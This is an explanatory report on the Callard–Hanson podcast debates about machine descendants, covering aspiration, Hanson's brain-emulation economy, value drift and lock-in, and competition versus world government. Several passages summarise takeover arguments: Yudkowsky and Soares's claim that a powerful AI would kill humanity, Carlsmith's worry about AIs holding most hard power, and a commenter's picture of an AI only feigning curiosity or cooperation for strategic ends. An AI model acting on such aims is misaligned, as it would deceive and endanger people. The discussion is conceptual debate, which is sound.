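# Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on AI, machine descendants and the values of the future

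## The two speakers, their podcast and Hanson's picture of a machine future

Agnes Callard is a philosopher at the University of Chicago who works on ancient philosophy and ethics. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about the long-run future. Since 2021 they have recorded a podcast, *Minds Almost Meeting*. In several episodes they argue about whether people today should accept descendants, including machine minds, whose values differ greatly from their own, and whether competition or government should shape such a future. Callard came to the argument with a view of how a single person works to care about something new, and Hanson with a view of how the values of whole populations change as they adapt to new circumstances. His most detailed example is an economy of computer copies of human brains.

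### Callard and the theory of aspiration

Callard has taught at Chicago since 2008, the year she finished her doctorate at Berkeley. Her curriculum vitae (Callard, 2025) lists three books: *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018), *On Anger* (2020), which she edited, and *Open Socrates: The Case for a Philosophical Life* (2025), which treats thinking as something two people do together. Many of her academic papers are on Plato, Socrates and Aristotle. She also writes for general readers, with a regular column in *The Point* from 2019 to 2021 and essays in *The New York Times*, *The New Yorker* and *Harper's* on subjects that include apology, college admissions and the value of the humanities. No title in the curriculum vitae, which runs to August 2025, mentions artificial intelligence.

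Most adults can remember not caring about something that now matters a great deal to them, such as a political cause or a kind of music. Callard tries to explain such changes through aspiration, her term for the process by which a person works to acquire a value that she does not yet fully grasp. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she says the change has "less the character of deciding and more the character of learning". She rejects the familiar explanation that outside forces put the value there, because it leaves out the hard work that people remember doing. She also rejects the other familiar explanation, that people decide to acquire the value. A decision needs reasons, and someone who cannot yet see what is good about philosophy has no proper reason to decide to become a philosopher.

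Her usual example is a student who signs up for a music appreciation class. The student needs the class because she cannot hear much in a symphony. If a friend asks why she is taking it, she may reply that classical music is one of the great goods of our civilisation. Callard told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018) that this answer will sound a little hollow, and that the student will not be able to add much to it. The student has other motives that she finds slightly embarrassing: people she admires are in the class, or she wants a good grade, or she likes the idea of being cultured. These motives are enough to get her to attend, but they do not explain why it bothers her that she is there for the grade.

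Callard calls the student's reason a proleptic reason, meaning one that an aspirant acts on while knowing that she does not yet fully grasp the value behind it. Its proximate face consists of the motives she has now, and its distal face points to the motives of the person she is trying to become. She gets from one to the other through a good deal of practice and imitation, repeating things until she gets them right without knowing beforehand what "right" is. If this works, she will put on a quartet without a grade to motivate her, and she can say what she is listening for.

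A classmate who wants only the grade is instead showing what Callard calls ambition. He knows exactly what he will get if he succeeds, and he will finish the class wanting the same sorts of things as when he started.

Some philosophers will say that the theory adds nothing. Internalists about reasons hold that a person has reason to do only what serves the desires she already has, or those she could reach by reasoning from them. On their view, the student already wants to become a music lover, and the class serves that ordinary desire. Callard denies this in her 2016 paper *Proleptic Reasons*, arguing that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. She told Marshall that the student's dissatisfaction with her own motives is an attempt to acquire a desire and should not be counted as another desire. She compares it to an arrow in flight, whose motion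 a list of positions fails to capture. The comparison clarifies her position but will not persuade anyone who thinks that motion is only a series of positions.

Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, a claim that bears on her debate with Hanson. She told Marshall that this is because aspiring is a form of learning, and "you cannot learn what is not the case". She told Cowen that she had tried to describe a person aspiring to be a gangster, but every version she wrote could equally well be read as a story about ambition. She concluded that we only count someone as aspiring if we think the goal is good. The two claims differ, because the first depends on what is good and the second on what onlookers believe is good. The difference hardly matters for a music student, but it matters a great deal when the people who judge a change have little in common with the people who undergo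 it.

### Hanson and the age of em

Hanson has a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. With Kevin Simler he wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), about hidden motives in everyday life. He is less inclined than Callard to see a change of values as learning. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than we like to think, and more from people adapting to new situations. If he is right, descendants in a very different situation will hold attitudes that trouble us, just as ours would have troubled our ancestors.

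In the book, Hanson develops a scenario for one such situation at length. He takes a single technology as given and asks what standard results in physics, economics and the other social sciences imply about a world that has it. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation and does not recommend the outcome. The hardback came out in June 2016 and a revised paperback in June 2018, so the book predates the language models behind today's chatbots.

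The technology is the brain emulation, or em, a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. In a talk that shares the book's title, Hanson says that engineers would need cheap and fast parallel computers, a way to scan an individual brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The em would remember having been the person who was scanned. Its makers would not have to understand how a brain produces thought, just as an emulator can run an old program on a new computer without anyone knowing how the program works. Without that understanding, they could copy or erase an em, run it faster or slower, and make a few tweaks to its mind, but they could do little to redesign it. Hanson leaves aside whether an em would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as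 the original.

Most of the economics follows from copying. A skilled worker today earns a high wage because there are few like her. Once a firm can train one em and copy it a million times, that scarcity is gone. Hanson told Gizmodo what would then set the wage for each type of job, and his answer fits on one line:

wage ≈ *h* + *T*/*N* + *c*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em brain, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *N* is the number of trained copies, and *c* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. If training costs as much as ten years of hardware rental and a million copies share that cost, each copy's share equals about five minutes' rental, and the wage is little more than *h* plus *c*. Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available,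 almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of about four of the hardware cost. He calls such wages Malthusian and points out that most humans before the industrial era lived at that level, as nearly all animals always have.

Governments could in principle prevent this. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could push em wages up and that strong global coordination could limit copying, although he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. His prediction of low wages therefore depends on both cheap copying and his assumption that no one is in charge.

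Economic growth would also speed up. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Factories can already make machines quickly, but more machines are of limited use without more workers. With ems, factories could make the workers too, and Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or faster. The whole era might last only a year or two, but an em running at a thousand times human speed, which he takes to be typical, would experience that as one or two thousand years.

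Ordinary humans could not live on em wages and would all have to retire at once. They would start out owning all the capital, so as a group they would become very rich. People who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. Hanson recommends making such arrangements and expects that some places will and others won't.

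Most ems would be copies of a few hundred to a thousand unusually productive people, and the copies of each person would form a clan whose members trust each other more than family members do today. They would live in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger or disease, and would work most of the time. Short-lived copies, each split off from an em for a single task, would do much of the work. Hanson's example is a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job and only one of them continued to the next morning, so he remembers a life of leisure even though, across all the copies, he spent more than 99% of his time working. Hanson predicts that the other 999 would see their ending as something like a party they won't remember, rather than as death, because a competitive world selects for ems who can take that attitude.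 He adds that most ems would think it good to be an em.

A critic at the economics site Econlib (2016) objected to how Hanson fills in such details. Hanson often reasons that ems, as copies of humans, will do what humans do in the same situation, yet he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. The critic asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of the details roughly the opposite of Hanson's. Hanson does allow for selection. He expects ems to be smarter, harder working, more religious and more often married than the average person, because those traits go with productivity now, though he calls these predictions weak. The objection seriously weakens his portrait of em society but matters much less for his account of wages and growth, which doesn't depend on any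 particular personality.

The scenario's other weak point is its forecast for the rest of AI. Hanson had asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in the last 20, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, so he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway there when ems arrived. Language models have since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In the book, he gave an unconditional probability of at least 5% that his analysis would usefully inform the future. He raised the figure to 80% in a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that other software would improve gradually over a wide range of tasks, so ems would still find plenty of work whenever they came. He dismissed the idea that one team might suddenly invent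 a general artificial mind as "pretty crazy".

Part of Hanson's picture would still apply if ems never came, or came late. He extends his reasoning about wages to any robots that can do what people do and are cheap to make. What he says about marriages, clans and religion, however, depends on minds that began as human ones. His debate with Callard covers both ems and newly designed artificial minds. In this report, "machine descendants" means either kind, regarded as humanity's successors in the way children are their parents' successors.

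### The podcast

Hanson and Callard were near strangers when they began recording. In the blog post that announced the podcast, also called *Minds Almost Meeting*, Hanson describes two academics with a shared taste for abstraction and very different training. He is a futurist who explains people by what shaped them in the past, while she is a classicist who explains them by what they aspire to. He also relies on large formal systems such as game theory and economics, because he thinks the many people who have tried to use them have already removed many of their contradictions. He writes that philosophers like Callard use little beyond simple logic, which makes their arguments accessible to more people but, he expects, also leaves more incoherence in them.

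Episodes are unscripted conversations of about an hour, usually without a guest. Of the 34 consecutive episodes that Callard and Hanson released between February 2022 and June 2023, seven name a guest in the title. By mid-2026, Apple's podcast directory listed 107 episodes by Callard and Hanson. The podcast's website has transcripts, and the one for *Future Generations* includes the interruptions and unfinished sentences.

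Shortly after the launch, Bram and Applied Divinity Studies interviewed the two for the newsletter *The Browser*, in *Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on the secrets of communication*. Hanson complained that most podcasts consist of soft questions that let a guest deliver prepared speeches. He wanted a conversation in which the other person might "challenge you and derail your speech". Callard wanted somewhere to ask questions before she knew quite what she was asking, which she finds nearly impossible in writing. She said that in small talk people rush to agree on a message, such as that the weather is bad. She and Hanson are willing to put off agreeing for a long time, so they have to keep checking whether they mean the same thing.

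They also differed on how useful disagreement is. Callard said she does not see how other people help us reach accurate beliefs unless they disagree with us. Hanson agreed that a challenger is useful, but thought that a person can challenge a view without holding a different estimate of the truth, and that people would be more accurate if they disagreed less. He also admitted that he tends to choose topics that will highlight their differences, rather than simply ones he is curious about. A remark in an episode may therefore be a position that one of them is trying out, so it is weaker evidence of a settled view than a passage in a book.

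Five episodes bear most directly on AI and the future:

- *Future Generations*, one of the ten with which the podcast began in 2021
- *Utopia*, 29 December 2022
- *Alignment and Competition*, 17 May 2023
- *AI Risk*, 31 May 2023, with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto
- *The Crisis of Culture*, 23 October 2025

The dates from 2022 onward are release dates from the podcast feed. Hanson and Callard list the last of these episodes on their website as *The Clash of Culture* and date it 21 September 2025.

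## Should we accept descendants whose values differ from ours?

In *Future Generations*, Hanson and Callard start with the simpler question of why it matters to us that anybody comes after us. Callard thinks the usual answer has a flaw, and that flaw later becomes the basis of her main objection to Hanson's readiness to accept very strange descendants.

### The pyramid-scheme problem

In *Children of Men*, a novel by P. D. James and later a film, people stop being able to have children. Nobody will die any sooner because of it, but society falls into violence and apathy. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses the story in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to argue that much of what we value depends on the world going on after we die. Someone looking for a cure for cancer counts on this, and so does a parent who hopes her children will pass on what she taught them. Callard, too, panics when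 she imagines the last generation, and the thought horrifies her more than that of her own death.

The trouble is that humanity will certainly end one day. Let M(*n*) mean that the lives of generation *n* have meaning, and let *N* be the last generation. If each generation's life has meaning only through the next one, then:

- M(*n*) holds only if M(*n*+1) holds.
- There is no generation *N*+1, so M(*N*) fails.
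- M(*N*−1) then fails too, and so does M(*N*−2), and so on back to us.

Callard calls this a pyramid scheme. Mark Johnston had earlier compared it to a Ponzi scheme in his review of Scheffler's book for Boston Review. He argued that if we need only for somebody to come after us, only the last generation lacks what it needs. The collapse reaches back to us only if we need successors whose own lives are worth living. Johnston finds it hard to accept the first claim without the second, because a future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy would demoralise him as much as no future. So anyone who depends on successors for meaning will also care what those successors are like.

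Callard had already developed the worry in *The End Is Coming*, an essay she wrote for *The Point* early in the 2020 pandemic. She compares it to a food shortage that starts because shoppers expect others to stockpile. If we expect people in the distant future to lose heart, they can no longer give meaning to the generations before them, and the discouragement spreads back to the present. Preventing this depends on whether the last generation can find something to care about. The passengers who attacked their hijackers on United Airlines Flight 93 showed that people can act bravely when they expect to die, but they could still act for the sake of others who would live, which the last generation could not do. Callard says she does not know what, if anything, would be left for that generation to care about. She wants scientists and politicians to delay its arrival and humanists to prepare people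 for it.

Hanson doubted that people would behave as they do in the film. In real disasters, he said, they cooperate far more than disaster movies suggest. Callard replied that an outside threat can bring people together, but that this disaster is only a piece of knowledge. Even good evidence about how people would behave would not settle her problem, because it would show what people must believe to keep going, not whether they would be right to believe it.

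He then turned to game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Players who meet repeatedly can still cooperate, because a player who cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. If they know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. If they never know which round is the last, cooperation can survive. Suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Players who respond to any cheating by cheating forever can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Hanson thinks humanity can reasonably live the same way, with a last generation that does not know it is the last.

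Callard was not reassured, and the analogy has a flaw. Players gain something from each round of the game itself, but in the pyramid scheme each generation gains only through the next one. Not knowing when the scheme will end therefore hides the problem without solving it.

Hanson also compared two civilisations to show how much people value a connection across time. One has a billion people and lasts 10 generations, and the other has a million people and lasts 10,000. Both contain ten billion lives, but Hanson says people clearly prefer the long-lived one, even though most of its members could never meet. Callard suggested the less comforting explanation that people imagine themselves inside each world, and that in the long-lived one they are probably far from the end, where it is easier to deceive themselves about the pyramid scheme.

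*Is Time Us, Space Them?*, the blog post in which Hanson first made the comparison, offers a third explanation. People compete with their contemporaries much more than with their ancestors or descendants, so a civilisation stretched across time seems full of allies, while one stretched across space seems full of rivals. Hanson and his co-author, the AI researcher Katja Grace, were inclined to reject this instinct as a morally irrelevant accident of evolution. Hanson added in February 2025 that a poll had confirmed the preference, but the preference is consistent with all three explanations. It would help to tell them apart if people were asked which world they would choose if they had to live in its last generation.

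Hanson's appeal to belonging is more convincing. He said people find meaning in being part of something larger than themselves, and someone who takes her family on a good holiday enjoys the holiday too. A person can likewise be proud of belonging to a long human story. Callard agreed that a shared pursuit of this kind is different, because everyone who takes part benefits. She objects to a life whose whole value lies in other people's lives. Her grandparents survived the Holocaust, and in her family every decision had to be good for the children. She asked whether anyone ever benefits if each generation lives that way.

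Hanson thought she was describing an extreme view that few people hold. He compared losing the future to watching from a colony on Mars as an asteroid destroys the Earth. The colonists would be terribly sad, but they would carry on. Callard insisted that she feels a dread of nothingness, which is much worse than sadness. She asked what he would say if evidence showed that people in the infertility scenario really did give up. He answered that perhaps they had wanted humanity to reach some threshold of achievement and now knew that it never would. A threshold would stop the regress, since generations beyond it would not need successors to complete the project. Hanson did not say where the threshold might lie or whether humanity has already passed it.

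Johnston gives a simpler answer, which is that conversation, music, love and stories bring a joy that needs nothing later to justify it. If he is right, the argument's first premise is false, and even the last generation can have lives worth living. Callard gives much the same answer later in the episode, when she says that we resist the pyramid scheme by investing in the present.

### The case for letting values drift

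Hanson was more interested in how far our concern for descendants depends on their sharing our values. A grocer may be hurt when his children leave a shop that the family has run for ten generations, but most of us would tell him to accept it. But most of us would reject our children over some things, such as becoming Nazis. Hanson's central forecast is that our descendants will become very different from us fairly soon. Many readers of *The Age of Em* told him they found the ems already too different from us and would rather everything ended.

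People who worry about this call it value drift, a change from one generation to the next in what people or their successors care about. Some of them want value lock-in, which means fixing the values of future minds so that they cannot drift. Parents have never had much power to do this, because they cannot directly control what a child comes to value. The makers of a machine mind might be able to set its values directly and limit how the mind can change afterwards, so Hanson thinks we need to decide whether anyone should do this.

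Hanson's case against lock-in begins with attitudes we hold that would have troubled our ancestors. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists some of them for the writer Zvi Mowshowitz: we have stopped worshipping our ancestors' gods, we talk back to authority, and we put romance above duty to family. If earlier people had been able to lock in their values, we would not have the values we now defend.

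He adds that people judge a change differently before and after it happens. The transporter in *Star Trek* records the positions of a traveller's atoms, builds a copy on the planet below and discards the original atoms. Hanson says that when people imagine they are about to step in, only about half think the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine they have just stepped out, everyone is sure that the person who went in was them. He thinks we look at history in the same way, and readily identify with the changes that led to us but doubt the ones that would come after us.

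Hanson's most dramatic example is farming. Foragers lived in small, egalitarian groups with plenty of free time and little property. The change to farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, brought slavery, class inequality, longer hours, worse food and more disease. Anyone who compared only those two ways of life would have chosen to stay a forager, and could not have foreseen what farming would eventually make possible. The example supports Hanson's point that large gains can be impossible to foresee. It is much less reassuring about who receives them, since by his own account the farmers were worse off.

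Lock-in also requires someone to choose what to lock in. In Lantz's paraphrase of a conversation with Grace, Hanson describes a ladder of abstraction. A person might accept the loss of a favourite song as long as people still like hip hop, or the loss of hip hop as long as they still like music. She might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson says he can find no principle for where to stop. Grace answers that you have reason to preserve whatever you do value. That is a fair reply, but it does not help someone who is unsure at which level of abstraction her values lie.

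Mowshowitz disputed the history because he thought most people from the past would, after some initial shock, come to endorse many of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replied that argument seldom changes values, and that people mostly go along with the world around them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that this reply creates a problem for Hanson. If Aristotle would have come to agree with us about slavery after enough reflection, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and he had a reason to let values change. If he would still have been horrified, it is hard to see why he should have welcomed us.

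Carlsmith also thinks that approval after the fact is a poor test, because almost any mind is glad that it was created instead of a different one. A civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, for example, would be grateful that we had not interfered.

Callard instead attributed the transporter result to people knowing a lot more when they look back. But our descendants will differ from us in values as well as knowledge, so we won't be able to tell from their approval which difference produced it.

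Callard also doubted that our acceptance matters very much. People in every age have complained about the young and tried to stop change, and the change came anyway. Future people may even change more because we disapprove, as the children of restrictive parents sometimes do. This argument works well for human children, but it does not answer Hanson's point about machines, whose makers might be able to prevent them from rebelling.

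Callard's more interesting reply is that we might gain things we cannot foresee. The ancients valued small communities and thought every man should have fought in a war. Giving those things up brought rewards they could not have foreseen. She said that even Aristotle, who had the most capacious mind she has encountered, could not have described 2020 well. She argued that if the potential for new forms of greatness is large enough, we will not be able to predict it, and so we will not be able to control it. Hanson objected that the ancients might not have counted our gains as gains. Callard agreed and said she was claiming only that nobody foresaw them.

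Even if we can't predict our descendants' values, we may still be able to control them. We would need foresight to steer our descendants towards an unknown good, but we could block a change without knowing what it would have brought. Callard's argument shows that we might lose a great deal through lock-in without ever knowing it, but it doesn't show that lock-in would fail.

### Descendants without love or stories

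Many people fear competition because they think the best parts of human life are a waste of effort for anyone trying to compete. Our descendants will need to reproduce and give instructions, but they may not need to fall in love or tell stories. Hanson described this fear of a future full of workaholic machines, and Callard used it to argue that two of his views are in tension.

When Callard raised the pyramid-scheme problem, Hanson had said that people without successors would be sad but would still appreciate their lives. They can do that because they have goods in the present, of which love and stories are among the most important. But Hanson also wants us to be open to descendants who may have neither. Callard argued that to see such descendants' lives as valuable, we would have to detach ourselves a little from our own way of valuing life and attach ourselves more to whatever they will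 value. The more we do that, the more our lives depend on the future, and the pyramid-scheme problem returns.

Hanson first said that we have other choices, such as a world government that limits competition, but Callard pointed out that he doesn't like that option. He then argued that the things we treasure are competitive, in the sense that they evolved through competition. Callard answered that being competitive is different from having arisen through competition. A trait that arose through competition in one environment may be useless in the next, and a lot of bad things arose that way too. Hanson conceded that the claim about origins is easier to justify, and that war and torture have the same origin. He still expects many human traits to remain useful. For example, if storytelling has a function, some kind of story will probably survive, though the stories may change.

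That is most plausible for ems, because they start out human. Hanson acknowledged that someone who builds a new mind from scratch could leave out traits deeply embedded in ours. Even if the useful behaviour survives, the traits behind it may not. In an online discussion, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, one commenter argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not need curiosity or playfulness of its own, because it could work out when acting curious or playful is useful and do so strategically. It could cooperate with others in the same way, without the real friendship that the commenter wants to see survive. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson expects future AIs to care sincerely about our old disputes because we make them in our image, while Grace says ChatGPT can only pretend to care, and only briefly.

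Callard's objection does not show that Hanson contradicts himself. People can love their own families and still think that a monk's life is worth living. Hanson could say the same about his descendants, provided that their lives contained some good of their own. But when Callard asked how we could value descendants who had lost love and stories, he did not say what that good would be. He replied that love and stories probably won't disappear.

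### Whether descendants can aspire on our behalf

Callard does not bring her theory of aspiration into *Future Generations*, though it might seem to offer the justification that Hanson needs. The two came close to making the connection in *Aspiration*, another of the first ten episodes. Hanson said he was surprised that anyone wanted their values to change, because he mostly heard about changing values from people who feared value drift in machine descendants. Callard replied that most people sense that the world is full of good things they cannot yet appreciate. She was talking about individuals, and extending her theory to a change that takes many generations is an inference from her work rather than her own claim.

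The main obstacle is that aspiration is something a person does. The foragers who took up farming were not trying to appreciate the good in social hierarchy, and a descendant who grows up with a value has no earlier self who worked to acquire it. In *Can We Change Values?*, a December 2025 discussion with Hanson, Callard said that you change your own values by trying to appreciate more fully something whose goodness you already dimly see. If you absorb values from the people around you, she said, you have not changed your values yourself. Hanson objected that people can choose their company, or their films, for the effect they expect on their values. He also asked why he should care whether a process counts as an exercise of agency. By Callard's standard, most of the change Hanson describes is not aspiration, because it comes from people adapting to their circumstances.

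A chain of aspirants might come closer. Suppose a composer half grasps what a new kind of music could be, works at it, and teaches students who understand it better and take it further. Each learns something, and after ten generations the composer might not recognise the result as music. A fast em could do all the learning itself, over a thousand years of its own time. But Callard holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, so we would have to know that the chain led to good values before we could call it aspiration. So we cannot use her theory to decide in advance which descendants to accept. The theory does give us a reason to be wary of lock-in, because a mind that cannot change its values cannot learn to appreciate anything its makers overlooked.

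### Whether machine minds are a different kind of change

At the end of *Future Generations*, Callard asked Hanson whether he hoped to persuade people by example. Perhaps people who watch enough travellers come out of the transporter and recognise themselves will expect to do the same. Hanson said yes, but he also knows many people who accept every way of life in human history and still refuse machine minds. Callard suggested that such a person might see that all the others went through and still wonder whether they would be themselves afterwards. Hanson added that the earlier travellers all went to a garden, while this one may be going to a metal planet.

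Hanson (2025) was less willing to grant the difference in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. In his summary, they argue that training a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances, just as evolution gave little sign that humans would like sucralose or sex with contraception. They conclude that a powerful AI will want things we cannot predict and will kill us to get most of them. They add that happy states of mind are rare among possible minds, so the AI's own existence will probably have little value.

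Hanson replies that this argument proves far too much. Selection and training will change our human descendants too, so by the same reasoning they would want unpredictable things, feel no joy and kill anyone weaker. Some people object that AI will change faster. He answers that culture also changes values quickly, and that he sees no reason to measure time by the clock rather than by how much the minds involved experience. Others object that human desires are less pliable, but he thinks culture makes them quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare, that a mind's training predicts nothing about what it will later want, and that all our influence must come at the start. He thinks we might have a long period in which to reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

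The evidence is mixed on whether values can be predicted. In comments on a repost of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals imperfect detectors for useful things, and new stimuli can trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism.

Carlsmith had already answered an earlier version of Hanson's charge, that people who worry about AI "other" the AIs, fearing them as an alien group when human descendants could become just as strange. Carlsmith agrees that it would be wrong to dismiss a mind because it runs on silicon, but notes that Yudkowsky does not do this. He also thinks some differences justify fear, such as a greater willingness to kill. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will train them to fit into a human economy,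 and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith has two doubts that don't apply in the same way to human descendants. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from fitting in to sharing our values, and assumes too readily that laws protecting humans would still hold once AIs had most of the hard power.

Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's other claim, that human values will drift a long way even without AI, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. If our human descendants would create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection, then someone who cares about the future has a reason to influence their values too, and the comparison with AI gives her no reason to relax about either humans or AIs. Carlsmith does not think this requires locking in today's opinions, since we can leave room for changes that we would endorse on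 reflection. He is still uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel the same discomfort about controlling what AIs value.

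## Competition, world government and AI risk

In the last part of *Future Generations*, Hanson and Callard discuss how anyone could influence what future people or machines value. They come to the question through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible for anyone, anywhere. Hanson recalled telling an audience that, so far in history, people have influenced the future overwhelmingly by having descendants, cultural as well as biological. Someone who helps her family, her profession or her country strengthens a group that may carry on her habits, including the habit of helping the group. He worries that a habit of helping everybody indiscriminately will die out because it doesn't strengthen any group that would carry it on.

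Callard objected to the altruist's life itself, which she thought Aristotle would call slavery, because for him a slave is someone whose life aims at another person's happiness. She thought he would add that being everyone's slave is ineffective, since a slave needs a particular master to tell him what to do. Altruists who help distant strangers have no such instructions, and it is hard to know what is good for someone else. Hanson thought this made altruism harder without ruining it. His own argument is about which habits will last, and it doesn't show that those habits are good.

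### Competition or government

Hanson expects natural selection, whether of genes or cultures, to keep shaping the future for a long time. He sees governance as the main alternative, and he thinks both are dangerous.

Competition might remove things we value. Hanson mentioned an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that even consciousness might evolve away, leaving a "Disneyland without the children". Competition can also be wasteful. Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes a race to colonise space in which colonists burn up much of what is there to grab it first, because nobody owns it yet.

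The waste from such a race depends partly on whether settlers can defend what they have taken. In an online discussion of a talk by Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition, one commenter estimated an 80% or so chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that basis he guessed that leaving "locusts", rivals bent on consuming and expanding, entirely unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. These numbers are guesses, but someone who accepted them could take Hanson's worry about waste seriously and still think that preventing it doesn't justify a world government.

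Hanson worries that nothing would keep a world government well run. A badly governed country today falls behind its neighbours, so competition between countries disciplines their governments. A world government would face no such competition, and if it could also put down rebellions and censor its critics, it might become what Hanson calls a "big bloated parasite" that limits free expression, innovation and growth.

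Callard suggested that aliens might supply the discipline. Hanson answered that this would just be competition on a larger scale. He expects aliens to exist but estimates that we will meet them in roughly a billion years, which would give a bad government plenty of time to decay. Such a government might also prevent the growth that would let us meet the aliens on equal terms. He recommended moving slowly and only a little towards world government, and testing along the way.

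When Callard doubted that anyone could easily set up a world government, Hanson said that we are already halfway there, because much governance is informal. Members of an elite talk to each other, settle on an opinion and decide who else counts as elite. There used to be many competing elites, but Hanson thinks they have now largely merged into one, which leaves no rival to do better when that elite makes a mistake.

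Hanson's example is the Covid pandemic. At first, health officials made their own recommendations. Then elites around the world discussed what should be done and agreed on a view, and the experts went along with it. Hanson had wanted governments to consider variolation (giving people a small dose of the virus in the hope of a milder illness) and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers. He said no country allowed either. Anyone who broke with the consensus would have lost their place in the elite, and with it the chance to do anything else. He sees the same uniformity in the regulation of telecommunications and nuclear power.

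This overstates how uniform the response was. Sweden kept most of its shops and primary schools open in the spring of 2020, while China sealed off whole cities, and in February 2021 Britain approved a study that deliberately infected volunteers. Governments also faced the same virus with much the same evidence, which is a simpler explanation for some of the similarity. Hanson's account fits better where a policy stays the same for decades in countries with very different needs, as he believes nuclear regulation has.

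### Callard's reply that there is only one path

Callard said that the merged elite looked to her like a product of competition. People who favour competition usually also favour open borders and worldwide exchange. Once the barriers come down, ambitious people everywhere compete in the same place and for the same top schools. Hanson added that when everyone in a society shares one idea of status, competition forces each of them to pursue it, which gives them good reason to hold the opinions that the existing elite rewards. The competition ends in coordination and an entrenched status quo, which is what Hanson had feared from government.

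Callard concluded that Hanson was wrong to offer a choice between competition, which brings innovation, and governance, which brings coordination. She sees a single path, in which competition leads to governance.

Hanson agreed that competition inside one society has this effect. His em economy illustrates this well, though neither of them mentioned it. Employers there choose from all of humanity, and most of the workers are copies of at most a thousand people.

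Still, Callard's conclusion is too broad. Her argument works best where peers decide who wins, as they do in universities and much of public life. A company that sells to customers can ignore its rivals' opinions and still beat them, sometimes because it ignored them. Open competition may therefore produce conformity about what is respectable while still producing new goods and machines.

Hanson still saw value in competition between societies. He said social norms used to differ more or less at random between isolated societies. Some norms helped a society innovate, survive or win wars, and those norms spread. A single world society can't test its norms this way because it has no other society to compare itself with. Hanson said he was pointing out the problem and had no solution.

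Hanson later supported the idea with an analogy from biology. In *Cultural evolution*, he and Callard discuss how habitats that geography breaks into many separate pieces seem to produce more innovation than unbroken ones. Hanson infers that the features all members of a species share matter more for innovation than the details that vary among them, because it takes many separate species to try out different versions of a shared feature. He suggests that cultures are like species in this respect. But cultures can borrow from each other much more easily than species can. Contact between cultures may make their norms more alike and also spread useful inventions faster, so the biological pattern alone can't show how much separation would be best.

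Hanson also insisted that we still have some choice. A country can support or resist stronger powers for the United Nations and decide how far to integrate with the rest of the world. Callard doubted that such choices matter much if people refuse a formal world government while pulling the "secret levers" that produce an informal one, and Hanson agreed. Callard thought they should be asking how to design competition that does not end in harmful coordination, or what kind of world government to aim for, given that we are getting one anyway.

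Hanson said that democracy replaces wars with elections, which do less damage, but that every party with a chance of winning may draw on the same elites and end up with the same policies. He wants forms of government that would resist this. He has proposed one, futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets are used to choose the policies most likely to achieve them, but he left discussion of it for another episode.

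### The cost of keeping societies apart

Callard asked how anyone would now arrange competition between societies. Long distances and language barriers once kept people apart without anyone planning it. Keeping them apart today would take closed borders and a locked internet, and so "heavy government regulation". Anyone who wants this kind of competition therefore needs a strong state to protect it. Hanson said space enthusiasts hope settlements around other stars will restore the old separation, but he thinks that is a long way off.

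China was the nearest thing to a rival society that he could name. He thought it was too early to tell whether the Chinese elite would merge with the American and European ones or remain distinct for a while. Some Americans who dislike their country's positions on genetic engineering or nuclear power hope that China will try something else.

Callard pointed out that this implies someone who wants real cultural competition should not be too welcoming or friendly to the Chinese, and should be inclined to reject them. Hanson agreed. He compared the problem to war, which looks as terrible to us as anything in the world but has been one of the main causes of cultural evolution over the last 10,000 years, because societies that did things better often won. He accepted that separate cultures do direct harm when they suspect and fight each other, and said we are torn. He did not recommend war or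 hostility.

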